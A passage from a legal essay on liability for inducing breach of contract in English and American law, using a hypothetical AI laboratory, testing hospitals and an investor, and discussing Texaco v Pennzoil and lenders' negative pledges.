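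*OBG* put this in doubt because it tied liability to the general principles for accessories, and courts have usually held that merely making someone else's wrong easier is not enough. Two Scottish judges then disagreed within a year. Lord Malcolm said in *Calor Gas v Express Fuels* (2008) that the wrong requires a positive act of inducement, but Lord Hodge said in *Global Resources v Mackay* (2008) that an inconsistent deal can be enough. Maitland Chambers' *It takes two to tango*, a barristers' guide, reports that the editors of two practitioners' textbooks doubted whether Jenkins's statement was still law, and that most academic opinion was probably against liability for mere assistance.

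Two High Court judges had fewer doubts about *Salvadori* in *Lictor Anstalt v Mir Steel*. The seller was an insolvent company that held equipment under a contract giving Lictor continuing rights over it. The company's administrators, who were selling the business, received two alternative offers from one bidder. They took the lower one, which did not require them to guarantee clean title to the equipment and left the bidder with the risk of a claim by Lictor. The deal went through a new company, Mir Steel, which argued that it had only bought what was for sale. In 2011 Mr Justice David Richards held, at a preliminary stage, that nothing in *OBG* cast doubt on *Salvadori*. Mrs Justice Asplin agreed after the trial in 2014. She refused to call Mir Steel's conduct mere facilitation, because it had obtained the assets by getting the seller to do what it knew the seller had promised not to do.

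The Court of Appeal has since addressed the point twice. In *Kawasaki v Kemball* (2021), as Hill reports, Lord Justice Popplewell held that inconsistent dealing can create liability only if it amounts to persuasion, encouragement or assistance and is capable of influencing the contract breaker's choice.

*Northamber* then applied this to an ordinary purchase. Northamber had a contract from 2017 to be the only UK distributor of displays imported by Genee, but Genee sold some directly to other companies, including IES, whose sole director was married to Genee's. Mishcon de Reya's *Third party liability for breach of contract* (2024) explains that the trial judge found that IES had the necessary knowledge and intention but had not induced a breach. Genee was already breaking the agreement, and IES's orders merely gave it another opportunity to do so.

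The Court of Appeal reversed this. Lord Justice Arnold reasoned that IES's involvement was necessary, because Genee could not break a promise of exclusivity without a buyer, and that IES had been willing to pay the price Genee charged. Genee's earlier breaches did not matter, because every sale to an outsider was a separate breach. He left open whether merely facilitating a breach would ever be enough for liability.

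The better distinction between IES and the sons in *Batts Combe* is that IES paid, which gave Genee a reason to break the contract, whereas the sons apparently gave their father nothing in return. The need for a counterparty cannot be the whole explanation, because a gift needs a recipient just as a sale needs a buyer, so the sons were as necessary to their father's breach as IES was to Genee's. Distinguishing the cases by payment is close to Roxburgh's second answer and fits Popplewell's requirement that the defendant's conduct be able to influence the decision. On this view, an informed investor cannot avoid liability by showing that the laboratory suggested September if the investor's $100 million was part of the laboratory's reason for choosing it.

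The second party can be liable even though the laboratory's promise to the hospitals was a promise not to do something. In a case about a Pink Panther film assembled from old footage of Peter Sellers after his death, the film's makers argued that nobody could be liable for inducing the breach of a purely negative promise once the rest of the contract had been performed. Lord Justice Bingham found the argument startling and pointed out that it would let a new employer knowingly hire someone who had promised a former employer not to compete.

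### The American test

American law varies by state, and courts often consult the Restatements, in which the American Law Institute summarises the law and tries to improve it. The Second Restatement of torts made a defendant liable if the interference was "improper", which courts judged by weighing seven factors. The Third replaces this test with a narrower list. Its rule on interference with contract is section 17 in the version released in 2020, but was section 16 in a draft reproduced on the Institute's blog, The ALI Adviser.

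Under the draft, a defendant is liable only if the plaintiff had a valid contract and the defendant intentionally caused a breach or disrupted performance through wrongful conduct. Conduct is wrongful if the defendant acted to appropriate the benefits of the plaintiff's contract, committed an independent and intentional legal wrong such as fraud, or acted solely to injure the plaintiff.

If Gye had known that Wagner was still bound, he would clearly have been liable under this test, since he wanted for himself the performances that Lumley had contracted for. The cases of the car dealers and IES are less clear. IES bought goods that Genee should have sold only to Northamber, so it arguably took some of the benefit of Northamber's exclusivity. The motor association's contracts, however, didn't entitle it to any cars, only to twelve months without resales, which the dealers had no use for.

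English courts ask whether the defendant knowingly and intentionally helped to cause the breach. Under the American draft, it also matters what the defendant was trying to get, which may be a significant difference. Someone who pays a promisor to do what a contract forbids may want nothing that the contract gave the promisee.

It is unclear how far American courts will follow the new test. A comment to the draft says that the Institute's purpose was clarity and that it did not intend to change the results of cases very much. Hill and Cetrino, in *Tortious Interference*, call the final version a dramatic change that raises the standards for liability, but they found few judgments citing it. A court that keeps the older test could still find an informed investor's conduct improper.

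### Acting to protect one's own right

A defendant that knowingly induced a breach may still have been justified. The best-established ground in England is that it was protecting its own right, which was equal or superior to the plaintiff's. Lord Nicholls's example in *OBG* was *Edwin Hill and Partners v First National Finance* (1989), in which the defendant was a lender with such a right. If in March the laboratory had sold the investor a September release, and in June had promised the hospitals six months of testing, the investor could probably use this defence for insisting on September.

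An informed second promisee comes later and can hardly use its own contract to justify inducing the breach, since every successful inducer ends up with a contract or something like it, as Gye did with Wagner. IES relied instead on its contracts with its customers, arguing that it would have broken them if it had not bought from Genee. According to Mishcon de Reya, the Court of Appeal rejected this argument because IES was mainly pursuing its own commercial interests, and its need to supply its customers did not give it a right equal to Northamber's.

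An investor that paid for a September release before it heard of the hospitals has a much better case. Lord Nicholls said that a person who unknowingly offers an inconsistent deal is not liable, even if the offer persuades the other side to default. If this investor learns about the hospitals in July and still demands a September release, it is knowingly pressing for a breach, but it is also enforcing a contract it made innocently. The investor and the hospitals both have personal rights against the laboratory, and neither did anything wrong in acquiring them. It seems fair to call those rights equal, for the same reason that MacLeod would let a buyer who learned of an earlier contract too late accept what the seller owes.

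Legal advice can also help, though not strictly as a justification. If an investor's lawyers tell it that a September release would not break the hospitals' contract, and it honestly relies on that advice, it may lack the knowledge or intention needed for liability. Maitland Chambers cites two Court of Appeal decisions to this effect, the more recent being *Allen v Dodd* (2020). This defence is open to abuse, but the investor has to believe the advice, and a court may doubt that it did if it kept changing lawyers until it found one who agreed.

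### Damages, injunctions and undoing the deal

The contract breaker and the inducer can each be liable for the whole loss, but the victim cannot collect it twice. If the hospitals recovered $25 million of their $40 million from the laboratory, they could pursue the investor for the other $15 million. A comment in the American draft sets out this rule and adds that the law of restitution sometimes lets a victim recover the defendant's gain. Here, that would be the $20 million the investor made from the early release.

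In 2016 the English Court of Appeal held that a claimant who had settled with the contract breaker could still sue the people who had induced the breach, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported. The court also allowed a football agent to claim for the lost chance of earning money, although he could not show that he would probably have earned it. This could matter to the hospitals if the benefit of longer testing was uncertain. Suppose the last three months of testing had a 30 per cent chance of revealing a fault that later cost the hospitals $40 million. They could not prove that the testers would probably have found it, but by the same reasoning they might recover $12 million.

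Before a breach, the victim may be able to get an injunction, as Lumley did. English judges have also undone deals after a breach, and Maitland Chambers describes three examples. In *Esso v Kingswood Motors* (1974), a company that owned a garage had promised to buy its petrol from Esso and to make any new owner accept the same terms. Another company bought that company's shares and had the land transferred to one of its own subsidiaries to escape the promise. The judge ordered the subsidiary to transfer the land back. In *Hemingway Securities v Dunraven* (1995) and *Crestfort v Tesco* (2005), tenants sublet their premises without the landlord's consent, and the judges ordered the subtenants, who knew this was a breach, to surrender their leases.

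These orders reach results that property law alone might not. The guide's main example is a buyer who knows that someone else has an option over the land and that the option is unregistered. Under property law the buyer may take the land free of the option, as Geoffrey Green's mother did with Gravel Hill Farm. If buying the land was also a tort, a court might make the buyer give it back. That would remove most of the certainty that the House of Lords protected in *Green*, at least for buyers who know of the option. But only trial judges have made such orders. In two of the three cases the order was provisional, and none of the judges examined the tort in detail.

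Undoing the investment would not get the hospitals their testing. But in July they could ask a court to forbid the laboratory from releasing early and the investor from insisting that it do so. After the release, they would have only a claim for money.

### The September release under both tests

In the first case, the investor refuses to pay without a September date, and the laboratory would otherwise have waited until December. If the laboratory releases the model on 1 September, all the English requirements seem to be met. The investor has read the contract and knows that the testers received the model on 1 June, so it knows that a September release must be a breach unless the hospitals agree. It persuaded the laboratory to release early by making payment depend on the date. The breach is also more than a foreseen consequence, because the investor is paying for a release before December,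 which the contract forbids. An English court would probably hold the investor liable for the hospitals' $40 million.

The investor's best answer is that it expected the laboratory to buy the hospitals' agreement. If it honestly believed this, it did not intend a breach and is in De Winter's position. If it left the matter to the laboratory and didn't care what happened, it is closer to the union officials in *Emerald*. An investor that has read the contract takes a legal risk by leaving the matter to the laboratory, even though a groom may do nothing wrong by leaving the travel arrangements to his best man.

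The English result is less certain if the September date was already in the laboratory's standard terms. The investor is not necessary to the breach in the way that IES was, because a laboratory can release a model by itself, whereas a sale of cars needs a buyer. The hospitals would have to show that the promise to the investor influenced the laboratory's decision. The promise may have done so even if the laboratory proposed it, because the laboratory would then owe $20 million in compensation if it waited.

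The difficulty grows with the number of investors. Suppose the laboratory would earn an extra $15 million by releasing in September but would owe the hospitals $40 million for doing so. If it waited, it would owe $20 million to each investor holding the September promise. With one such investor, early release is worth $35 million to the laboratory, less than the $40 million it would owe the hospitals, so it waits. With two, early release is worth $55 million, so it releases. With three, the figure is $75 million, and it would still be $55 million without any one of the promises, so each investor can truthfully say that the laboratory would have released without its promise. This problem did not arise in *Northamber* because every sale there was a separate breach, whereas the laboratory releases its model only once. A court could avoid the poor result of letting all three investors off by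 asking whether each promise encouraged the breach, without requiring that it made the difference.

The American draft may produce a different answer even for the investor that demanded the September date. That investor committed no separate wrong such as fraud, and it wanted to make money, not to injure the hospitals. The hospitals would therefore have to argue that it was trying to appropriate the benefits of their contract. That argument would be easy if the laboratory had promised them exclusive use of the model until December and the investor had bought that exclusive use for itself. But the hospitals contracted for six months of testing, and the investor wanted the laboratory to cut that testing short, not to provide it to the investor instead.

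The hospitals could argue that they had bought control over the release date and that the investor took it for itself. This argument has some force, since the investor did pay to have the date set in its favour. But almost any contract gives one side some control over what the other does. If taking that control counted as appropriating a benefit, nearly everyone who paid for a breach would satisfy the test, and the Institute would have had little reason to list the other two kinds of wrongful conduct. A court that followed the draft closely would therefore probably reject the claim against the investor and leave the hospitals with only their claim against the laboratory.

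## Why the law holds the second party liable, and the case against it

The hospitals can already sue the laboratory, so it is not obvious why they should also have a claim against the investor. English judges have justified the tort on the grounds that the inducer helps someone else do wrong, and that contractual rights deserve protection from outsiders, much as property does. Critics reply that breaking a contract sometimes leaves everyone at least as well off, and that the law should not penalise the person who makes such a breach worthwhile.

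### Helping someone else do wrong

Lord Hoffmann relied mainly on accessory liability in *OBG*. He drew on *Allen v Flood* (1898), in which the defendants had persuaded a shipyard not to employ the plaintiffs. The jury found that the defendants had acted maliciously, but the House of Lords held them not liable because the shipyard had broken no contract and the defendants had used no unlawful means. Someone who persuades others to do what they are free to do is not an accessory to a wrong, however spiteful the motive.

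This justification works only if breaking a contract is a wrong. The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1881 that the only universal consequence of a binding promise is that the promisor must pay damages if the promised event does not happen. *Tortious Interference and the Law of Contract* (Varadarajan, 2001) describes how later writers developed this into an economic theory of breach. If Holmes was right, a promisor may either perform or pay damages, and an outsider who makes paying more attractive has not taken part in a wrong.

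Holmes's description doesn't fit Johanna Wagner's case, because the Court of Chancery forbade her to sing for Gye instead of letting her do so and pay damages. The hospitals, too, paid for six months of testing, not for either testing or a sum of money. Holmes is more convincing about goods that are easy to replace, since courts usually leave the disappointed buyer to buy them elsewhere and recover any extra cost from the seller.

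Accessory liability also does not easily explain why an inducer sometimes owes more than the contract breaker, since an accomplice would not normally owe more than the person who committed the wrong. In New York, for example, a victim who sues the inducer can recover losses that contract law would exclude, and sometimes punitive damages.

### Treating a contract like property

Lord Hoffmann also said in *OBG* that the tort treats contractual rights as a kind of property that deserves special protection. This idea is older than *Lumley v Gye*. Varadarajan traces it to the labour shortage after the Black Death, when the Statute of Labourers of 1349 let masters sue anyone who enticed their servants away. On her account the servants were free to leave, so the master had no claim against them. With no breach for the enticer to be an accessory to, the law was protecting something the master was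 thought to own.

If contracts were property, however, an honest mistake should be no defence. In *The Pirates of Pennzoil*, Epstein gives the example of someone who cuts down a neighbour's trees in the reasonable belief that they are his own. He normally has to pay. But an investor who has never heard of the hospitals' contract owes the hospitals nothing for inducing its breach.

Epstein replies that property law itself sometimes makes liability depend on notice, as it does with a bona fide purchaser. He compares the inducer to someone who knowingly buys another person's goods from a dishonest middleman and is liable along with the middleman. Holding the inducer liable takes away an ill-gotten gain and helps the victim when the contract breaker is insolvent or beyond the court's reach.

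This is a good defence of the knowledge requirement, but it makes contracts a rather weak kind of property, as one of the other appeals in *OBG* shows. Receivers whose appointment was invalid had taken over a company's assets in good faith, and the company wanted them to pay for its contracts as well as its land and goods. Good faith is no defence to taking over someone's land or goods, but the judges refused, by three to two, to apply the same strict rule to contracts.

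Harvey Perlman made a more basic objection in 1982. As Varadarajan explains, he pointed out that a promisee usually cannot force the promisor to perform and can claim only money. It would be odd for a buyer to own the seller's performance against everyone except the seller.

The accessory justification therefore seems better overall, and it is the one that helps the hospitals. They don't own the model or the release date, but the investor can still help the laboratory wrong them. The appropriation test in the American draft reproduced in The ALI Adviser is closer to the property justification, which may be why the hospitals' claim looks weaker under that test than under English law.

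### A breach that leaves nobody worse off

The main economic objection to the tort concerns what economists and lawyers call efficient breach. For example, a buyer values a machine at $100 and has contracted to pay $80 for it. Before delivery, a newcomer who values the machine at $130 offers the seller that amount. If the seller breaks the contract, it must pay the first buyer $20 in damages, which is the profit the buyer expected. The seller ends up with $110, which is $30 more than under the original contract. The first buyer loses nothing, and the machine goes to the person who values it most.

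Now suppose the newcomer will be liable unless the first buyer agrees to the sale. The first buyer can hold out for more than $20. The seller would pay up to $50 for a release, which would still leave it with the $80 it was going to get anyway. If they settle on $35, the newcomer gets the machine just as before, and the only difference is that $15 of the seller's gain goes to the first buyer. If the negotiations cost $6 in legal fees, that $6 is wasted. If the negotiations fail, the whole $30 gain is lost.

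Perlman concluded that an inducer should be liable only for an independently unlawful act, such as fraud. This rule explains why someone who forges a letter from an employee to get the employee dismissed is liable. But it would excuse Gye even if he had known that Wagner was still bound, and any investor who simply paid for an early release. Varadarajan objects that the rule leaves out the cases for which the tort is best known.

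Epstein thinks the danger to useful deals is exaggerated, because a party who wants to leave a contract can negotiate a release or arrange one in advance. He cites reports that the football coach Lou Holtz's contract with the University of Minnesota let him leave if Notre Dame offered him a job, which it did. Sometimes no release is needed. Alan Schwartz, whose work Varadarajan draws on, points out that a seller can often find a substitute as easily as a buyer can. If a similar machine is on sale for $110, the seller can deliver the original machine as promised and buy the similar one for the second buyer.

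McChesney (1999), in *Tortious Interference with Contract versus "Efficient" Breach*, argues that the tort apparently lowers bargaining costs rather than raises them, though he allows that data might show otherwise. Sellers who break contracts do not usually pay the right amount of damages without being asked. Without the tort, the newcomer therefore negotiates with the seller, and then the seller and the first buyer argue about compensation. With the tort, the newcomer can buy the contract directly from the first buyer, which takes only one negotiation.

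This works for a machine, but Varadarajan notes that it works less well for a singer. Lumley could not have transferred Wagner's services to Gye without her agreement, so Gye would have had to bargain with both of them. The investor is in the same position, because the hospitals can give up their right to further testing but only the laboratory can release the model.

The tort may not make the newcomer negotiate, although the critics and McChesney both assume that it does. If the seller has paid the first buyer $20 and that covers the whole loss, the newcomer owes nothing, because the rule against double recovery bars the first buyer from collecting for the same loss twice. Varadarajan describes American cases in which contracts fixed the damages in advance and the courts refused to award more against the inducer. In one, a clinic sued a hospital that had hired away its doctors, and the claim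 failed because the hospital had paid or promised to pay the sums fixed in the doctors' contracts. The tort therefore obstructs an efficient breach only if a court can stop the sale or can make the newcomer pay more than the loss that contract law recognises.

### A loss the court cannot measure

In the same example, the first buyer might actually value the machine at $140 because it has redesigned its factory around the machine, but be able to prove a value of only $100 in court. With the other figures unchanged, the seller would still gain $30 by selling to the newcomer and paying $20 in damages. The first buyer would lose a profit of $60 and receive $20, leaving it $40 worse off. The breach would destroy $10 of value by moving the machine from a buyer who values it at $140 to one who values it at $130.

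If the newcomer needs the first buyer's consent, this sale won't happen, because the first buyer would want at least $60 and the seller can't pay more than $50 without losing money. A buyer who values the machine at $100 will accept $35 for a release, while one who values it at $140 will refuse. Negotiation can therefore distinguish between these two kinds of buyer, which the court cannot do.

The tort can produce this result only if the newcomer could be liable for more than the same inadequate $20. Lillian BeVier argued in 1990 that the newcomer often could be, because tort damages can cover losses that contract damages leave out, such as harm to reputation. According to Varadarajan, BeVier thought the tort most useful where a promisee has invested heavily in one contract. For example, a company might spend a great deal finding out that another company is worth buying. A rival that reads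 about the deal in the newspaper can then offer a little more, perhaps because it saved the cost of the search rather than because it would run the business better. If rivals can do this freely, fewer companies will search.

Varadarajan accepts that the tort fills gaps in contract law but would rather fix contract law itself. She argues that courts should routinely order sellers to perform, and keep the tort for contracts where they can't order performance, like a singer's. Without that limit, a buyer might get the machine from the seller and extra damages from the newcomer. Her approach seems right for the machine, since an order to deliver it protects the whole $140 without anyone having to prove that figure. An order to perform would help the hospitals only if they found out before the release.

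Their case looks more like the second machine than the first. Suppose, as before, that early release is worth $20 million to the investor and an extra $15 million to the laboratory, but costs the hospitals $40 million, so the breach destroys $5 million of value. If the laboratory had to pay the full $40 million, it and the investor would have no joint reason to go ahead. But if the hospitals could prove only $25 million of their loss, the laboratory and the investor would gain $10 million between them while the hospitals lost $15 million. Such a shortfall in damages is a real possibility because the harm from a shorter test is hard to prove. It is also the best economic reason for holding the investor liable, provided the court can stop the release or award damages that contract law would not.

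### Texaco and the Getty deal

The most famous case on the tort is *Texaco v. Pennzoil* (1987), in which the Court of Appeals of Texas applied New York law. In late 1983 the oil company Pennzoil became interested in Getty Oil, whose directors were quarrelling with Gordon Getty. He controlled about 40 per cent of the shares as trustee of a family trust, and the J. Paul Getty Museum held nearly 12 per cent. Pennzoil, the trust and the museum signed a four-page memorandum under which the other shareholders would receive $110 a share. The trust would own four-sevenths of the company and Pennzoil three-sevenths, and the two would divide its assets if they could not agree within a year on how to restructure it.

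The memorandum needed the approval of Getty Oil's board, which thought the price too low. On 3 January 1984 the board voted 15 to 1 to accept the proposal if Pennzoil added at least $5 a share, payable later, and Pennzoil agreed. The next morning Getty Oil announced an "agreement in principle". But its investment banker kept looking for a better offer, and on 5 January Texaco offered $125 a share (it eventually paid $128). The museum and Gordon Getty accepted that evening, and the board accepted the next day.

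Texaco had seen the memorandum and the press release. Its executives wrote in their notes that they had 24 hours to "stop the train", which its chairman said probably meant Pennzoil. Texaco's witnesses testified that Getty's representatives had repeatedly assured them there was no binding contract. But the museum would not sell unless Texaco agreed to cover any liability to Pennzoil. The museum also refused to guarantee that the sale would not breach the memorandum, and wanted at least Pennzoil's price even if Texaco's purchase fell through. When Texaco's president asked his lawyers about the indemnity, they told him the only exposure was the cost of litigation.

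The Houston jury disagreed, and in November 1985 it awarded Pennzoil $7.53 billion in compensation and $3 billion in punitive damages. The appeal court upheld the compensation in February 1987 but reduced the punitive damages to $1 billion, which it thought enough to punish Texaco and deter others. Texaco filed for bankruptcy in April, and the Texas Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal in November. *The 40-Year Legacy of Pennzoil v. Texaco* (Curriden and Shrake, 2025) reports that interest had been accruing at $2.8 million a day. In December Texaco agreed to pay $3 billion in cash, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Settles Dispute Over Purchase of Getty Oil*.

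Whether this was an efficient breach depends almost entirely on how much Pennzoil lost. Pennzoil's experts treated the deal as a way of getting oil. It would have given Pennzoil 1.008 billion barrels of Getty's reserves at $3.40 each, whereas the company had been spending $10.87 a barrel to find new oil. The difference of $7.47 a barrel comes to $7.53 billion. Texaco called no expert witness to dispute this. After the verdict, Texaco's president told a newspaper that the company probably could not obtain the bond it needed to appeal.

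Epstein thinks the calculation was badly wrong. If a carpenter breaks a promise to make you a chair for $100 and another will make it for $125, you have lost $25, even if making it yourself would cost you $500. Pennzoil could have bought reserves from another company instead of drilling for them. Epstein estimates that Pennzoil's planned stake would have cost about $3.8 billion and was worth about $4.3 billion at Texaco's price, so the loss was around $500 million.

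Epstein has the better argument. At $10.87 a barrel, Pennzoil's three-sevenths of the reserves would have been worth about $11 billion to it, more than Texaco paid for all of Getty Oil. If Pennzoil had valued them so highly, it should have outbid Texaco. On Epstein's figure, the sale resembles the first machine example. Texaco's final price was $15.50 a share above the present value of Pennzoil's offer, or about $1.2 billion for all the shares, so the sellers could have compensated Pennzoil and still come out ahead. On the jury's figure, the breach did far more harm than good. A tort meant to make up for inadequate damages can evidently also lead to awards that are far too high.

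### Was there a contract to break?

The award is harder still to defend if Getty was free to change its mind. According to the press release, the transaction was subject to a "definitive merger agreement", which nobody had signed. There was testimony that lawyers had changed "agreement" to "agreement in principle" to show that the parties were not yet bound. The parties were also still discussing who would buy the museum's shares, because one arrangement might have triggered a tax penalty.

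Under New York law, people can bind themselves informally if they intend to, even if they plan to sign a fuller document later. The appeal court accepted that parties to such a large deal would normally expect a signed contract. But it noted that the trust and the museum had signed the memorandum, and that the press release described what shareholders "will receive", not what they might receive. It held that the evidence was mixed and the jury was entitled to decide. The ruling means only that a reasonable jury could have found a contract; the judges might not have found one themselves.

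Epstein thought Texaco might have done better to argue that the deal was too incomplete to enforce, whatever the parties intended. He also criticised the Second Restatement, which in some cases let a promisee sue the inducer even though the promisor had a defence and could not be made to pay. He argued that if Getty was free to walk away, Texaco should have been free to invite it to do so. The accessory justification supports him for the same reason it protected the defendants in *Allen v Flood*.

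The indemnity is weaker evidence than it looks. It shows that Texaco knew Pennzoil might sue, but a cautious seller could want protection even from a lawsuit it expected to win. The appeal court acknowledged that an indemnity does not necessarily imply liability. The indemnity is stronger evidence of inducement, because a seller afraid to break a contract can do so safely if somebody else will pay. An investor who promised to cover whatever the laboratory owed the hospitals would remove the laboratory's main financial reason to wait.

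Texaco's best defence would have been stronger in England, where an honest belief that there would be no breach protected De Winter. The Texas judge told the jury that knowing the facts that made the agreement binding counted as knowing of the agreement, even if Texaco believed that those facts did not create one. The American rule puts the risk of a legal mistake on the second party. That is reasonable when the earlier contract is clear, but harsh when experienced lawyers disagree about whether there is a contract.

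## Lenders who know of an earlier lender's covenant

A bank that lends to a company with existing debts often finds that the company has promised an earlier lender not to do what the new bank wants. Lawyers call such a promise in a loan agreement a covenant. The most relevant covenant here is the negative pledge, in which a borrower promises a lender not to give anyone else security over its assets. Like the laboratory's promise to the hospitals, it is a promise not to do something. Later lenders usually know of it or could easily find out.

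### What the first lender gets

Suppose First Bank lends a company $60 million without security and takes a negative pledge. Second Bank reads the pledge, lends another $60 million and takes security over everything the company owns. The company fails with assets worth $80 million and no other creditors. If neither bank had security, each would receive $40 million. Because Second Bank does, it collects its full $60 million and First Bank gets the remaining $20 million.

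First Bank wanted the pledge to prevent this, but a negative pledge usually gives a lender no right in the assets. The company promised to keep its assets free of security, but it did not give First Bank a right to seize them if it failed to pay. The company still owns the assets, so it can give Second Bank valid security. Waldock's point about treaties, that someone who promises not to use a power normally still has it, applies here too.

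In the United States, the parties may be unable to change this by agreement. Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law for the states, governs security over equipment, stock and other personal property. An official comment, reproduced in the Maine Legislature's *An Act to Adopt the Model Revised Article 9 Secured Transactions*, describes a debtor that gives one lender security and agrees that any later security over the same assets will be void. If the debtor then gives security to another lender, that security is valid and might rank ahead of the first lender's.

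First Bank has a remedy against the company. Breaking a negative pledge will typically let the lender demand immediate repayment, according to *A-Z of banking and finance* (2025), a guide by the English law firm Stevens & Bolton. The threat of repayment may restrain a healthy company, but it is worth little once the company has pledged everything to someone else. For this reason, the American legal scholar Carl Bjerre called the covenant a "hollow promise" in *Secured Transactions Inside Out* (1999). First Bank will therefore want a remedy against Second Bank.

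### Turning the promise into a lien

First Bank might argue that the pledge gave it a right in the assets after all. Courts sometimes recognise an equitable lien, a security right based on what the parties intended, even though they never completed a formal mortgage.

The leading example is the California Supreme Court's *Coast Bank v. Minderhout* (1964), although it concerned a sale rather than a second loan. In 1957 Burton and Donald Enright borrowed from a bank and promised not to sell or mortgage certain land without its consent until they repaid the loan. The bank recorded the agreement. In November 1958, still in debt, the Enrights sold the land to buyers who later conceded that they had known the agreement's terms. The bank could not collect the balance, so it asked the court to treat the agreement as a mortgage and order a sale of the land.

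The bank won. Justice Traynor held that a written agreement creates an equitable lien if it shows an intention to make particular property security for a debt, and that the lien binds later buyers and lenders with notice. The buyers argued that the bank had made an unsecured loan and merely kept the right to call it in if the Enrights sold, and courts elsewhere had read similar agreements that way. But the buyers had challenged the bank's case on the law without answering its factual allegations, which meant they had admitted that the parties intended to create security. The court therefore only had to decide whether the document could have that meaning.

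Seven years later, in the California Supreme Court's *Tahoe National Bank v. Phillips* (1971), the borrower did contest what the parties had intended. Beulah Phillips and her partners needed money within two hours for a property development. A bank lent her $34,000, and she signed its standard form promising not to sell or encumber her house. The bank's president testified that he took the form knowing it was really a mortgage. Phillips testified that she had not meant to sign anything like a mortgage. The majority held that a bank with mortgage forms on hand could not choose a different form and then claim that it had the effect of a mortgage. The form also forbade any new encumbrance on the house, which suggested that the form itself did not create one. Justice Sullivan dissented because he thought the president's testimony amply supported the trial judge's finding that the parties had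 intended a mortgage.

The majority distinguished *Minderhout* partly on the wording, but mainly because the Enrights had broken their promise and Phillips had not. Damages from the Enrights would have been useless because the bank could lose no more than they already owed it, which left a lien as the only remedy likely to work.

This is an odd explanation of a right in land, because a lien must exist before a sale to bind the buyer, so it can't depend on whether the borrower later sells. Unsurprisingly, the court in *Orange County Teachers Credit Union v. Peppard*, considering another agreement of this kind, observed that the two decisions had reached different results on substantially similar documents.

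Under either decision, First Bank has a weak claim to a lien. Its pledge covers all the company's assets without identifying any in particular, and it chose to lend unsecured although it could have asked for security.

### Stopping the second lender

First Bank might instead ask a court to forbid the company from giving the security, or Second Bank from taking it. Traynor left open whether a court would enforce the Enrights' promise by injunction. He doubted that the promise was a reasonable restriction on selling land when their bank already had a lien and could call in the loan. First Bank has no lien, so it needs the injunction more and can more easily defend the restriction as reasonable.

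But an injunction helps only if First Bank finds out before Second Bank takes its security, and neither the company nor Second Bank has much reason to warn it. After that, First Bank would need an order making Second Bank give the security up, and English courts have made too few orders undoing deals after a breach for a lender to rely on getting one.

### The bank that won and then lost

The remaining possible remedy is damages for inducing the breach, and the best-known award went to the sellers of a family business. According to the Wyoming Supreme Court's *First Wyoming Bank, Casper v. Mudge* (1988), the Mudges agreed in July 1981 to sell their welding company to a Mr Redding, who would pay over time. Until he had paid in full, he was not to mortgage the company's assets beyond its existing debts without their consent, which they could not unreasonably withhold.

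Almost as soon as Redding took over, he applied to the bank for $100,000 to cover obligations from his other investments. The bank lent the money and took security over the company's inventory and equipment, and nobody asked the Mudges. Redding then fell behind on the purchase price, and the Mudges took the company back in August 1982. They learned of the bank's security only when the bank tried to foreclose, which effectively shut the business down. They put up a $100,000 letter of credit to free the assets, and the bank drew on it.

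The courts upheld the bank's foreclosure claim in 1986. The Mudges then won a jury verdict of $123,997.33 against the bank for interfering with their contract with Redding. The award covered the $100,000, a $2,000 fee for the letter of credit and about $22,000 in interest.

The main practical issue was what the bank knew. Its loan file contained an unsigned copy of the purchase agreement, but the parties disputed when it had arrived and who had seen it. Redding testified that he had handed it over before the loan. The bank's president at the time said that in his opinion the file reflected knowledge, and that he would expect a bank to want to examine the agreement before lending $100,000 to someone buying a million-dollar business. The Wyoming Supreme Court held that this was enough for the jury. It accepted that wanting first priority is not improper in itself, but thought getting it by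 inducing a breach of a known covenant was a classic case of the tort.

An English court might have required more proof, because a copy in a file does not show that any lending officer realised the loan would cause a breach. The president testified as much about what the bank should have read as about what it had read.

The two verdicts are compatible. The bank had valid security, and it also had to compensate the people whose covenant it had helped Redding break. In the invented loan, if Second Bank keeps its $60 million and pays First Bank $20 million in damages, each ends up with $40 million, and Second Bank gains nothing from its valid security.

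That calculation assumes Second Bank would have lent without security. If it would not have, First Bank's loss depends on what the company did with the money. Suppose the company bought equipment with the loan, and the equipment is still worth $60 million. Without the loan the company would have had only $20 million of assets, so First Bank has lost nothing. If the company instead spent the money on things that now have no value, it would have had $80 million of assets without the loan. First Bank would have recovered its whole $60 million, so it has lost $40 million. The Mudges were closer to this second case, because Redding borrowed to cover his other investments and not to buy anything for the welding company.

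### A charge taken "for whatever it is worth"

In *DBS Bank Ltd v Tam Chee Chong and another* (2011), the Singapore Court of Appeal, the country's highest court, said that the same thing could happen between banks. An electronics manufacturer and its parent had borrowed from a group of banks without security and given them all negative pledges. By late 2008 the companies were in serious trouble. DBS, their main banker, was pressing them to repay S$9 million of short-term loans, and the manufacturer gave DBS a charge over 74.4 million shares in another company.

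DBS could hardly deny knowing about the pledges, since it had lent on the same terms. It noted in an internal memorandum that the companies' bank loans, S$318 million in all, were made on the basis of negative pledges. It wrote that it would seek legal advice and was meanwhile taking the charge "for whatever it is worth".

The court set DBS's charge aside under insolvency law because the manufacturer had wanted to favour DBS over the other banks. It added that if the charge had been valid, DBS might well have been liable to those banks for interfering with their pledges, so winning might have been futile. This was only a dictum, a remark that the decision did not depend on, and the court relied mainly on *Mudge* for it.

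The pledges had some effect before the charge. ABN AMRO, another of the banks, had asked for the same shares to be held in an account with it, and in October 2008 made this a condition of not calling in its loans. The manufacturer refused. Its parent's finance director cited his obligation to the other banks and the risk if they found out. A negative pledge may therefore be less hollow than Bjerre's phrase suggests, at least while the borrower still worries about being caught.

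### Reading a covenant without knowing what it means

Bjerre also criticised making liability depend on what the later lender knows. A lender that may be liable has to search for covenants in other people's contracts, but it cannot learn what the parties intended just by finding one, and in California that intention may decide whether the first lender has a lien. The bank's president and Phillips contradicted each other in court about what her form was for, and no later lender could have resolved this by reading the form. The Mudges' covenant had a similar problem, because it allowed mortgages up to the company's existing debt. A bank would have needed the accounts as well as the contract to know how much more it could safely take in mortgages.

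Bjerre proposed that first lenders file public notice of their covenants, which would then bind later lenders. This would shift the work to the party that can do it most easily, since First Bank already knows about its own covenant and Second Bank has to look for it. But filing removes the uncertainty about intention only if every filed covenant has the same legal effect. The rule would also have to cover lenders that know of an unfiled covenant. If their knowledge doesn't count, the result is the same as in Gravel Hill Farm. If it does, courts will still have to hold trials about knowledge, though probably fewer.

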